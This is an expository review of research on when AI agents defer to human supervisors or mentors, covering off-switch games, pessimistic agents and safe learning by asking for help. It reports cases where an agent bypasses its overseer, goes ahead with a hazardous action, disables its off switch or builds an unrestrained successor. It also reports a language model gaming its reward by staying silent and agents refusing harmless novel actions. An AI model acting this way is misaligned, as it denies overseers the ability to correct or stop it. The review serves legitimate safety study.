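*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an agent unsure what people want might still not defer. The first is that the agent might not value learning. I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may rationally avoid information because it might be misled. An agent may also rationally avoid information if it uses ranges of probabilities instead of single figures, or if it admits some chance of updating wrongly. Neth expects advanced agents to admit that chance, since exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction.

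This objection is weak in the original game, where the human is always right and the decision takes effect automatically. Waiting gives 10 or 0, acting gives 10 or −50, and switching off always gives 0. Waiting is at least as good as the alternatives in both cases, so even an agent that cared only about the worst case would lose nothing by waiting. But if the human can err, waiting might also end in −50, and such an agent would switch itself off without asking, which is harmless if doing nothing is safe.

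Neth's second reason is that the agent might not learn the person's real preferences. The person might lie or deceive themselves, or the agent might mishear. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. If the answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob should book without asking when e is above about 1.2%.

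Rob's choice looks reasonable because little is at stake. There is only a 10% chance that Alice would dislike the hotel, and if she did, she would lose 5 on average. The same reasoning can be dangerous when an agent's beliefs are mistaken. The agent that deleted the folder, for example, did so because it underestimated the chance that somebody needed it.

The game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. Neth argues that they must now give the agent the right initial beliefs about what people want, which is presumably just as hard. Deliberately making the agent less certain is a poor remedy. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence warranted had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of available actions.

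Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. An agent that defers must do what the person decides, whereas one that only learns the person's answer can ignore it. If the agent's beliefs are right, the freedom to ignore the answer can only help. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a similar result. A robot that infers the human's preferences from all the orders so far, and acts on those preferences, does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order.

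But this robot needs a correct model of the human. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys too little if its model omits something the human cares about, and too much if its model includes irrelevant extras. They recommend the more complex model, so that if the robot errs, it errs towards obedience. The coffee robot's model has an omission, because its training didn't cover whether vases matter. An agent in an unfamiliar situation is likely to have similar gaps, so it has good reason to accept a refusal even when its own calculation favours going ahead.

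### When the agent knows something the person does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider what happens when the human and the agent each have private information. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and an agent writes the code to do it. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

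| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is then 1. The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A person who knows this rule can tell from the question that the code is modern, and approves it only on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to 1.75, even though the agent now bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time.

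If the agent could also tell the person which kind of code it had written, the person could approve exactly the two combinations with positive payoffs, and the expected payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is one of the best policies when the agent can communicate everything it has observed, but this is not guaranteed when it can communicate only part of it. They show that in some games the agent defers less once it can send more messages, and in others it defers less because the person has become better informed. The expected payoff never falls in these cases, so less deference does no harm within the model. Garber and colleagues are still concerned, because a payoff function may leave out some of what people want.

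All of this assumes that the person draws the right conclusion from being asked. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows what can happen otherwise. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. The retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, and the robot's sensors show that a bracket is giving way. The operator on the floor cannot see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. To her, the retrieval is worth 49 on average, so she would approve it even if the robot asked. The robot expects this, so it avoids the penalty of 100 for asking and goes ahead with the hazardous retrieval.

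If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the question is enough to make her stop the retrieval. Tong suggests designing the interface so that people take requests as warnings, or keeping requests rare so that each one is informative. An agent that asks about everything unfamiliar loses this advantage, because the operator learns almost nothing from each question.

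### Trusting someone with one kind of decision

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) covers the reverse case, in which a person considers delegating decisions to an AI system. Its mathematics applies equally to an agent that considers deferring to a person.

Few real pairs could meet the conditions for one party to hand over every possible decision to the other. If both have the same values, the delegator must totally trust the other party: on learning that the other expects some quantity to be at least t, the delegator must also expect it to be at least t. If their values may differ, the delegator must essentially agree with the other's preferences between any two actions, once the delegator knows the beliefs and values behind those preferences.

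Deferring on only one kind of decision requires much less of the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain whenever it is going to rain and a 40% chance whenever it is not. These forecasts are badly calibrated, since it always rains after a forecast of 60%. But someone who knows nothing about the weather can let the forecaster decide whether to take a bet on rain, whatever the bet's price, and will never be worse off on average than if they had decided themselves.

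Herrmann and colleagues also consider two parties who face different problems. In one example, Alice and Bob use the same beliefs, values and rule to decide whether to open boxes that contain gains or losses. Alice can open three boxes. Bob can open the same three and two more that cannot contain a loss. Each person's score is the expected loss from wrong decisions minus the expected gain from right ones, so lower is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57. Alice should therefore delegate to Bob, although he judges boxes no better than she does.

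A supervisor's general record can mislead an agent deciding whether to ask. If the agent refers only strange cases, the supervisor faces harder problems than usual, and someone who is wrong about 5% of routine questions might be wrong about 40% of these. The agent needs to estimate the supervisor's error rate on the questions it would actually ask.

### When the situation is new to both

The owner of the vase knows better than the coffee robot what the vase is worth to them, so their error rate is low and the robot should ask. But suppose an agent finds an undocumented setting on a server and asks the server's owner, who has never heard of it either. The owner knows what they want from the server but can't tell whether changing the setting would provide it. If they have to guess, their error rate, e, is 50%, and waiting is worth 2 in the +10/−50 example, half as much as acting.

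Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that separates these effects. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C),

where π′(U) is how quickly the probability of approval rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. Unfamiliarity tends to increase σ², which makes the answer more valuable. But if the human doesn't understand the situation, approval barely depends on U, so π′(U) is close to zero and the first term almost disappears.

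Higher stakes do not solve this problem. In the table, the chance of gaining 10 stays at 90%, while the loss in the other 10% of cases varies. Switching off is always worth 0.

| Loss if the action is bad | Act | Wait, if the human errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which waiting is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 8.05 | 5% |
| 50 | 4 | 7.6 | 36% |
| 500 | −41 | 3.1 | 15% |
| 5,000 | −491 | −41.9 | 2% |

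If the supervisor is wrong one time in ten, the agent should act when the loss is 5 and ask when it is 50 or 500. At a loss of 5,000, the agent should switch off without asking, because the supervisor would approve the disaster too often. The agent can tolerate the most supervisor error, a rate of 50%, when the loss is 90 and it has no preference between acting and switching off.

In the last row, wrong approvals cause almost all the damage, so a supervisor who refuses whenever in doubt can still be worth asking. If they reject half of the good actions but approve only 0.5% of the bad ones, waiting is worth 4.5 − 2.5 = 2, which is better than switching off.

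A person who can recognise danger can therefore help even if they don't know how to do the task. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, simulated such a person in a grid world where lava appeared across an agent's usual route after it had been trained. At each step, the agent chose whether to act or ask, while the human chose whether to trust it or intervene. Asking and intervening were both penalised. The human knew nothing about the goal and, when intervening, picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere, and it completed the task without entering the lava. But both sides learned this by trial and error, which doesn't help an agent facing an irreversible hazard for the first time.

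If the supervisor is unlikely to know the answer, the agent can try to make the question easier by explaining what it has found. In the +10/−50 example, an explanation that reduced the supervisor's error rate from 40% to 10% would raise the value of waiting from 3.4, which is less than the value of acting, to 7.6. Likewise, in the file-deletion game, the person could make the best decision once they knew what kind of code the agent had written.

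The agent can also gather evidence itself. Suppose a trial run on a copy of the data detects 80% of bad outcomes and never raises a false alarm. Acting only if the trial succeeds is worth 9 − 1 = 8, more than asking even a fairly reliable supervisor. After a successful trial, also asking the supervisor is worthwhile only if they err less than 10% of the time. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that other sources of information may weaken a robot's reason to keep its off switch, because the robot could disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The agent should therefore investigate in ways that leave the person able to stop it.

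If neither an explanation nor a test is possible, the agent can fall back on a safe default. In the game, the default is switching off, and the other payoffs are measured against it. But stopping can do damage, for example halfway through moving a database. Suppose stopping has a payoff of −20 in the +10/−50 example. A wrong refusal then turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 20, and waiting is worth 7 − 30e. This beats acting only if the supervisor errs less than 10% of the time, compared with 36% when stopping has a payoff of 0. An agent that might need to ask about such a task should do so before it starts, while a refusal would still do little harm.

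## A pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor

In the off-switch game, the robot averages over its beliefs about an action's value, so a robot that badly underestimates a danger will go ahead without asking. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that depends less on such averages. It considers many theories of how the world works and judges each plan by the plausible theory in which it turns out worst. It can also call a mentor, who may be a human or a policy the designers already know to be safe. The mentor chooses the agent's next action rather than approving or rejecting a proposed one.

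### Choosing by the worst plausible model

At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A world-model predicts how likely each observation and reward is, given the next action and everything that has happened so far. The agent begins with a weight for each world-model and updates the weights after each step using Bayes' rule, which shifts weight toward the models that predicted better.

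The designers choose a number β between 0 and 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is. The agent takes its world-models in order of weight, heaviest first, until their combined weight is more than β. For each policy it could follow, it works out the expected future reward in each of these models and keeps the lowest figure, the policy's pessimistic value. It then picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value:

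π^β = argmax over π of min over ν in M^β of V(π, ν),

where M^β is the set of selected models and V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in model ν. Later rewards count for less, and the value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has three models and can take a novel action or a familiar one.

| World-model | Weight | Value of novel action | Value of familiar action |
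|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |

If β is 0.90, models A and B are enough, because their combined weight is 0.95. The worst case for the novel action is 0.8, which is better than 0.5, so the agent takes it. If β is 0.96, the agent must also include model C. The worst case for the novel action then drops to 0, so the agent takes the familiar action.

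An agent that maximised expected value would take the novel action, which is worth 0.84 on average. At a β of 0.96, the pessimistic agent therefore gives up an average of 0.34 to avoid a 5% chance of getting nothing.

A pessimistic agent can be less cautious than one that maximises expected value. At a β of 0.90, the pessimistic agent ignores model C. Suppose the novel action is worth 0.55 in models A and B and 0 in model C, while the familiar action is worth 0.54 in all three. The novel action is then worth about 0.52 on average, so an agent that maximises expected value would avoid it, but the pessimistic agent would take it. The method protects only against dangers that appear in the selected models, so its safety depends on a high β.

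### When the agent calls the mentor

With a β of 0.96 and no mentor, the agent would never take the novel action, so it would never find out whether model C was wrong. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) similarly proves that agents that can only act or abstain have no safe way to explore if every input is very unfamiliar. Cohen and Hutter's agent leaves exploration to the mentor.

The agent also keeps weighted models of what the mentor would do. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates X, the value of acting as that mentor would in that world. It compares X with Y, the pessimistic value of its own best policy. It calls the mentor if

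X > Y + Z,

where Z is a positive random number. It also calls the mentor whenever Y is 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition.

They suggest drawing Z uniformly from between 0 and 2. Suppose β is 0.96, so that Y is 0.5, and the agent is sure that the mentor would take the novel action. The agent draws model A 80% of the time. X is then 0.9, and the agent calls if Z is less than the difference between X and Y, 0.4, which has a probability of 20%. It draws model B 15% of the time and then calls with a probability of 15%. If it draws model C, it doesn't call. The total probability of a call is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.15, or about 18%. If β is 0.90, Y is 0.8 and the probability is only 4%. If the agent were sure that the mentor would take the familiar action, it would never call, because X could not exceed Y.

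This part of the trigger can lead the agent to defer when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case. The zero condition covers the case where the agent sees no safe action. If the familiar action became unavailable at a β of 0.96, only the novel action would remain, with a worst case of 0, and the agent would certainly call the mentor.

Suppose the mentor then takes the novel action and the agent receives a positive reward. Model C predicted no reward, so its weight drops to zero. The worst case for the novel action rises to at least 0.8, and the agent can take it without help when the same choice comes up again.

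### What Cohen and Hutter prove

The first result is that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually comes within any chosen margin of the mentor's value, however small, and never falls further behind again. It may also exceed the mentor's value. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever β is.

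The second result is that the probability of calling the mentor goes to zero, again with probability 1. The agent may still keep calling forever. For example, an agent that called with probability 1/t at step t would average about 7 calls in its first thousand steps and 14 in its first million, and the total would keep growing.

The third result is about unprecedented events. An event is any property of the agent's history up to and including its latest action, and it can be as broad as "everyone is probably about to be dead". Cohen and Hutter prove that, as β approaches 1, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will never cause a given event unless the mentor has already caused it.

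The proof uses a twin of the true world-model that makes exactly the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts a reward of zero forever. (Model C could be such a twin of model A.) Until the event happens, both models fit every observation equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If β is high enough, the agent must include the twin among its selected models. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst case of 0. The agent will prefer an action with a positive worst case, and if there is none, the zero condition makes it call the mentor.

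The guarantee can fail if misleading observations reduce the true model's weight, and the twin's with it, until the twin drops out of the selected set. The probability of this is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's initial weight. If that weight were one in a million, the designers would need a β of 0.99999999 to keep the probability of failure below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. If the true model reached a weight of 0.5 and its twin had a thousandth of that weight, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

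All three results assume that the true world is among the agent's world-models. The performance results also require the mentor's real policy to be among the mentor-models, and actual rewards to stay above some positive minimum so that the zero condition occurs only finitely often. The theorem on unprecedented events also requires that a program can recognise the event within the world-models' time and memory limits. Otherwise the agent's set of models might not contain the twin.

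The theorem covers actions that cause the event immediately. Designers can extend it to delayed harm by defining the event as "taking an action that will probably lead to disaster". But this event may be too hard to compute for the theorem to apply, as Cohen warns in a forum post explaining the design, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020).

### Acting without an estimate of the stakes

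The coffee robot could not estimate what it would lose by breaking the vase, but a pessimistic agent doesn't need a single estimate. Nothing in the robot's training is evidence against world-models in which the vase is precious, so those models keep their weight. If β is high enough to include a model in which breaking the vase has a value of 0, the robot will reach around the vase. If it can't reach around it, and every other action also has a worst case of 0, the robot will call the mentor.

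The agent becomes cautious wherever its plausible models disagree about the consequences, so its designers do not have to build a novelty detector. They also do not have to list possible disasters, because for every event simple enough to recognise, the set of models already includes one that matches the true environment except that it predicts disaster after that event.

The mentor also has an easier job than a supervisor who must judge an unfamiliar proposal, because the mentor only has to choose a safe action. Cohen and Hutter point out that people might fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet never carry one out themselves because it is too complicated.

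Judging stakes is still difficult, though. To choose β well, the designers need some idea of how much weight the agent gives to the models that matter. The agent also can't rank unfamiliar hazards by severity, because a twin predicts zero reward forever whether the event is the end of humanity or the first use of a new font.

### Harmless firsts

The theorem applies to every event in its class, so it restricts harmless and beneficial new events as much as dangerous ones. An office agent might refuse to open its first spreadsheet in Finnish, or to try a better way of filing, until the mentor had done so.

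Nearly everything an agent does is new in some respect, and the design handles this by giving more weight to simpler models. "The first deletion of a database" takes few words to describe. "The first deletion of a 14-kilobyte file on a Tuesday after two failed searches" takes many, so under a prior that favours short descriptions, its twin has too little weight to affect the agent unless β is extremely high. β therefore determines how simple the description of a new event must be for the event to stop the agent. This is more useful than treating every new input alike, but simplicity doesn't measure importance, since a trivial event may be easy to describe and a real danger may depend on a complicated combination of circumstances.

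The protection also ends once a precedent exists. If the mentor deletes one obsolete database, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't delete another. "Deleting a database that has no backup" might still be unprecedented, but it is a more complex event, so the agent needs a higher β to avoid it. Mentors would therefore have to consider what each of their actions permits the agent to do later.

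### Too much pessimism

Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good, which gives some reason to worry about worst-case planning. The agents in that line of research maximised the worst possible return. Cohen and Hutter's agent is less pessimistic because it takes the worst case only across its selected models and still averages over chance within each model. Lowering β reduces its pessimism further.

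Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, tested a related safeguard, which blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. They simulated an agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown rewards, and counted any reward above a threshold as an explosion that ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, the most cautious version of the safeguard blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. Intermediate versions did about as well as a simpler safeguard that averaged over all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse on reward or explosions.

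The experiment had no mentor, and an episode ended if the safeguard blocked every action. It therefore tests worst-case caution but not Cohen and Hutter's whole design. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce excessive caution.

Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it began to act, and that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be at a β high enough for people to trust it. In a comment on Cohen's post, Rohin Shah doubts that any method that ignores what people value can be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other AI techniques. The proof that calls to the mentor become rare holds for any β, but it sets no limit on how long this takes, so it doesn't settle whether the agent would be useful.

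Cohen and Hutter reply informally that people often overlook patterns that their own observations make at least 99% likely to be real. An agent with a β of 0.99 could exploit those patterns and so outperform a human mentor. Cohen also thinks that a moderate β might prevent some of the worst behaviour. Suppose an agent can't tell whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or on which keys someone presses on a particular keyboard. Seizing the keyboard would be an excellent choice under the second theory but a poor one under the first, so an agent that includes both would leave the keyboard alone. The agent needs only enough pessimism to include the first theory, which may already have considerable weight. The paper presents this as motivation and says that such reassuring arguments need more rigour.

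### Computation and the true world

The agent is intractable with a large set of world-models. To choose an action, the algorithm in the paper examines every sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to some horizon. With 10 actions, 10 observations and 2 rewards, there are about 10²³ ten-step sequences, and the agent must evaluate them in every selected model.

Cohen and Hutter expect better approximations of Bayesian reasoning to make pessimistic agents more practical. In his post, Cohen suggests training an adversary to search for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. He admits that such shortcuts might invalidate the safety results. If the adversary overlooks the one model in which the plan is disastrous, the agent will go ahead with the plan.

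Designers could make the calculation easier by using fewer models, but they would be more likely to leave out the true world. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by allowing the set to contain every world-model that a program can compute or approximate. Assuming that the set includes the true world is then a mild assumption, but the calculation becomes infeasible. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) observes that the physical world is far more complex than any agent within it. One alternative is a guarantee that weakens with the distance between the real environment and the agent's models. But this usually requires a model that is roughly right everywhere, and realistic approximations often fail outside the conditions they were built for.

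### Later versions

One later design applies pessimism to imitation. Developers often train a language model to earn rewards while penalising it for straying too far from a model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why this penalty may not restrain a capable agent in novel situations. A careful imitator cannot rule out many things that people would never do, and the agent can exploit that uncertainty. They trained a language model to play a teacher whose reward depended on how positive a student's replies sounded. It learned to say nothing and received a neutral score for each empty reply. Most of the penalty came when it first went silent, and staying silent added little.

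As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose that the agent take each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human assigns to it, and ask for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The agent goes left with probability 0.2, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.5. If the models agreed, it would never ask. Cohen and colleagues have not tested this remedy because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of it.

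*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the 2020 design. Its agent maximises ordinary expected value, but it believes rewards could be as low as −L, where L is a large number, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it could lose far more from an unfamiliar plan than it could gain. It calls a mentor whenever the expected value of its best plan is −1 or lower.

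In the three-model example, suppose model C predicts −L instead of 0 for the novel action. The action is then worth 0.84 − 0.05L on average, so the agent prefers the familiar action once L is above 6.8. If only the novel action is available, the agent calls a mentor once L reaches 36.8. Raising L has a similar effect to raising β, except that the agent always takes model C into account instead of ignoring it when β is below a cut-off.

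Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent's own policy will never be the first to cause a given simple event. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this leaves no probability of failure, and the required L does not depend on how complex the real world is. But each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event doubles both the required L and their upper limit on the expected number of safety calls. They also prove a bound on regret, the agent's shortfall against its best mentor, whereas the 2020 results give no rate of learning.

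The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, so that it can learn strategies it would not try alone. These handovers become rarer only slowly. Suppose the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead (a discount factor of 0.99). With the schedule in the proof, after a million steps it still starts a session with a mentor about once in every 100 steps it controls itself. Each session lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor is in control about 70% of the time. After a billion steps, the mentor is still in control about a quarter of the time. A person could not supply that much help, though a trusted AI policy might.

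Ebtekar and Cohen say that their agent is also uncomputable and avoids harmless novelties, including achievements that its mentors could not match. They call for experiments to test whether any value of L is both safe and useful. They also note that a mentor who would never cause a disaster when starting fresh might cause one after taking over the agent's unfinished work.

They also worry that the agent might build a successor without the same restraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Their theorem should rule this out if the event is simple enough for the chosen L and no mentor has ever done it. But a mentor who routinely writes and launches programs may already have set the precedent.

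## Learning from a mentor when mistakes are permanent

The pessimistic agent guards against disasters by considering a vast set of world-models, which makes its decisions impossible to compute. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) tries a method that needs less computation. Its agent, which doesn't model the world, measures how far its present situation is from those where a mentor has already shown it what to do, and asks the mentor for help if the distance is too great.

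A problem called "Heaven or Hell" motivates the design. An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state with high reward, the other leads to a state with low reward, and the agent can never leave either state. Suppose that Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, Hell gives 0, and the agent has a million steps ahead of it. If it flips a coin, it earns about 500,000 less on average than an agent that knows which action leads to Heaven. A better learning rule can't help, because the agent gets no evidence until it has acted, and then it can't undo its choice.

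Most research on learning agents avoids this problem by assumption. Some researchers reset the agent periodically, or assume that it can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. Others tell the agent in advance which actions are safe. A subtler approach is to compare the agent only with the best it could do from the state it has reached. An agent in Hell then performs perfectly, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues put the performance guarantees of Cohen and Hutter's agent in this last group.

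Their own, stricter standard defines regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and each follows its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the regret over T steps is T − 1.

### Carrying an answer from one situation to another

The design builds on the earlier *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, in which Plaut and colleagues ignore ordinary rewards and consider only catastrophes, which they define as irreparable errors. At each step, the agent observes its situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates an action. Each action taken has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole task.

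Small risks matter because the probabilities of surviving each step multiply. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Learning theorists usually require only that the average loss per step shrink toward zero, but when mistakes are permanent, the total loss must shrink toward zero.

The agent never observes these probabilities, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. Everything it learns about danger comes from the mentor. Since it may never meet the same situation twice, it also needs a reason to believe that an answer from one situation applies to another. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. They describe each situation by n numbers, so that it is a point in n-dimensional space, and assume that for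 any two situations x and x′

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Here π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in x, and L is a constant. If the agent is in x and copies what the mentor did in x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.001, copying adds at most 0.01 percentage points of risk.

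The extension adds rewards and lasting consequences. The agent's action now affects which state comes next, some states have no exit, nobody resets the agent, and the number of states is infinite. Local generalization changes slightly to require that an action copied from a similar state lead to nearly the same distribution of next states as the mentor's own choice.

### Why similarity and a perfect mentor are not enough

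Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with both of these advantages can still fail. If its rate of asking falls to zero, there are worlds in which the mentor never causes a catastrophe but the agent's chance of causing one approaches 100% as the number of steps grows.

In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing which action is safe in one section gives no clue about the next.

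Suppose that there are 10,000 sections, that L is 1, and that the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess adds a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. Together, they leave the agent about 1 chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

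The agent must therefore also assume that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. It starts with a family of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and this family must have a finite Littlestone dimension. That dimension is the largest number of mistakes an ideal learner could make before identifying the mentor's pattern, if it saw the mentor's action after every step.

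A weaker condition, finite VC dimension, is enough if the situations are also reasonably spread out. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the family contains every possible combination of two actions. For example, rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" make up a family with finite VC dimension. A learner can soon locate the unknown distance roughly, but an adversary could keep it unsure whether to brake by placing each new obstacle closer to that distance. Requiring the situations to be spread out prevents this.

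### A default learner with a distance check

One of the algorithm's two parts is an ordinary learner that proposes an action at every step. In Plaut and colleagues' concrete version, the learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy and picks each action with probability proportional to the total weight of the policies that choose it. At random steps, it asks the mentor what to do, as practice, and then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.

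The other part checks the proposal before the agent acts on it. The agent keeps a list of unfamiliar states in which it asked for help and what the mentor did in each. Among the entries where the mentor took the action the learner proposes, the agent finds the state nearest to its current one. If that state is within a fixed radius ε, the agent takes the action. If it isn't, or if there is no such entry, the agent asks for help, copies the mentor and adds the new state to the list.

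The coffee robot's learner proposes to reach straight across the work surface, as the mentor has done many times when the surface was clear. With a vase in the way, the nearest state in which the mentor reached straight across may be far from the current one, so the robot asks the mentor, who reaches around the vase. The next time a vase stands in about the same place, a proposal to reach around it passes the check, but a proposal to reach straight across still doesn't, because the nearby example shows a different action. A state is therefore familiar or unfamiliar only in relation to the action the agent intends to take, which makes the trigger for asking more precise than a general novelty detector.

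### From few mistakes to high reward

Plaut and colleagues prove their result with three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. An example with one dimension, two actions, a million steps and L = 0.1 shows how the reductions combine. Suppose a learner that saw the mentor's action after every step would make at most 5 mistakes.

The first reduction covers an agent that sees the mentor's action only when it asks. The agent asks at random, about 31,600 times or once every 32 steps, and learns only from those answers. It may therefore make up to 32 times as many mistakes, so the limit rises from 5 to 158.

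The second reduction adds the distance check, with a radius of 0.001. The agent can now depart from the mentor's choice only by copying something the mentor did within that radius. The learner makes at most 158 mistakes, and each now adds a risk of at most 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.01%, so the agent's total chance of catastrophe is at most 1.6 percentage points higher than the mentor's.

The third reduction extends the guarantee from safety to reward without changing the algorithm. The agent never observes the risks, so its behavior doesn't depend on them, and the safety guarantee holds simultaneously for every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalization. In particular, it holds when "catastrophe" is defined as ending up in some group of states with low rewards. The agent is therefore nearly as good as the mentor at avoiding every such group. Regret then comes from reaching worse states,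 which lowers reward by at most 1.6% of the possible total over a million steps, and from taking worse actions in those states, which loses at most 1 unit of reward for each of the 158 mistakes. Total regret is about 16,000 out of a possible million.

The final theorem combines these steps. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

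T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where T is the number of steps and n the number of dimensions. The exponent is always below 1, so both grow more slowly than time. The average regret per step approaches zero, and so does the rate of asking. Plaut and colleagues believe that this is the first such guarantee for an agent with infinitely many states, permanent mistakes and no resets.

### What the guarantee costs

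An exponent below 1 may still be very close to 1. The table gives the bound for a million steps, again without constants, and how many steps the agent must take before the bound falls to 1% of that number.

| Dimensions | Exponent | Bound for a million steps | Share of steps | Steps before the share reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 31,600 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10% | 10¹² |
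| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 934,000 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

In the one-dimensional case, the office agent would need 50,000 working days to reach 10⁸ steps at 2,000 actions a day. With ten dimensions, the theorem allows it to ask for help at more than half of its first million steps. These are worst-case upper limits, so a real agent might ask far less often, but limits this high give a supervisor little reassurance about their workload.

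Because an agent is always somewhat out of distribution, the number of questions it asks can grow exponentially with the dimension of the space. Apart from states where the learner's proposal was wrong, any two states on the agent's list with the same action must be more than ε apart, since otherwise the later one would have passed the check. The number of questions about these states is therefore limited by how many points fit into the space at that spacing. On a line of length 1, about 10 points fit at a spacing of 0.1. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the number is on the order of 10 billion, so an agent could ask at every one of its million steps without coming close to filling the cube.

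A wider radius reduces the number of questions about unfamiliar states, and the theorem's radius grows from 0.001 in one dimension to about 0.28 in ten. But each mistake can then do more damage, so the learner must make fewer mistakes, which takes more practice questions. In ten dimensions, unfamiliar states account for about 285,000 questions and practice for about 534,000.

The earlier paper allows more questions in exchange for a bound on the risk of catastrophe that is somewhat lower. Its exponent for questions is (4n+1)/(4n+2) in n dimensions, which gives 100,000 questions in one dimension and about 720,000 in ten.

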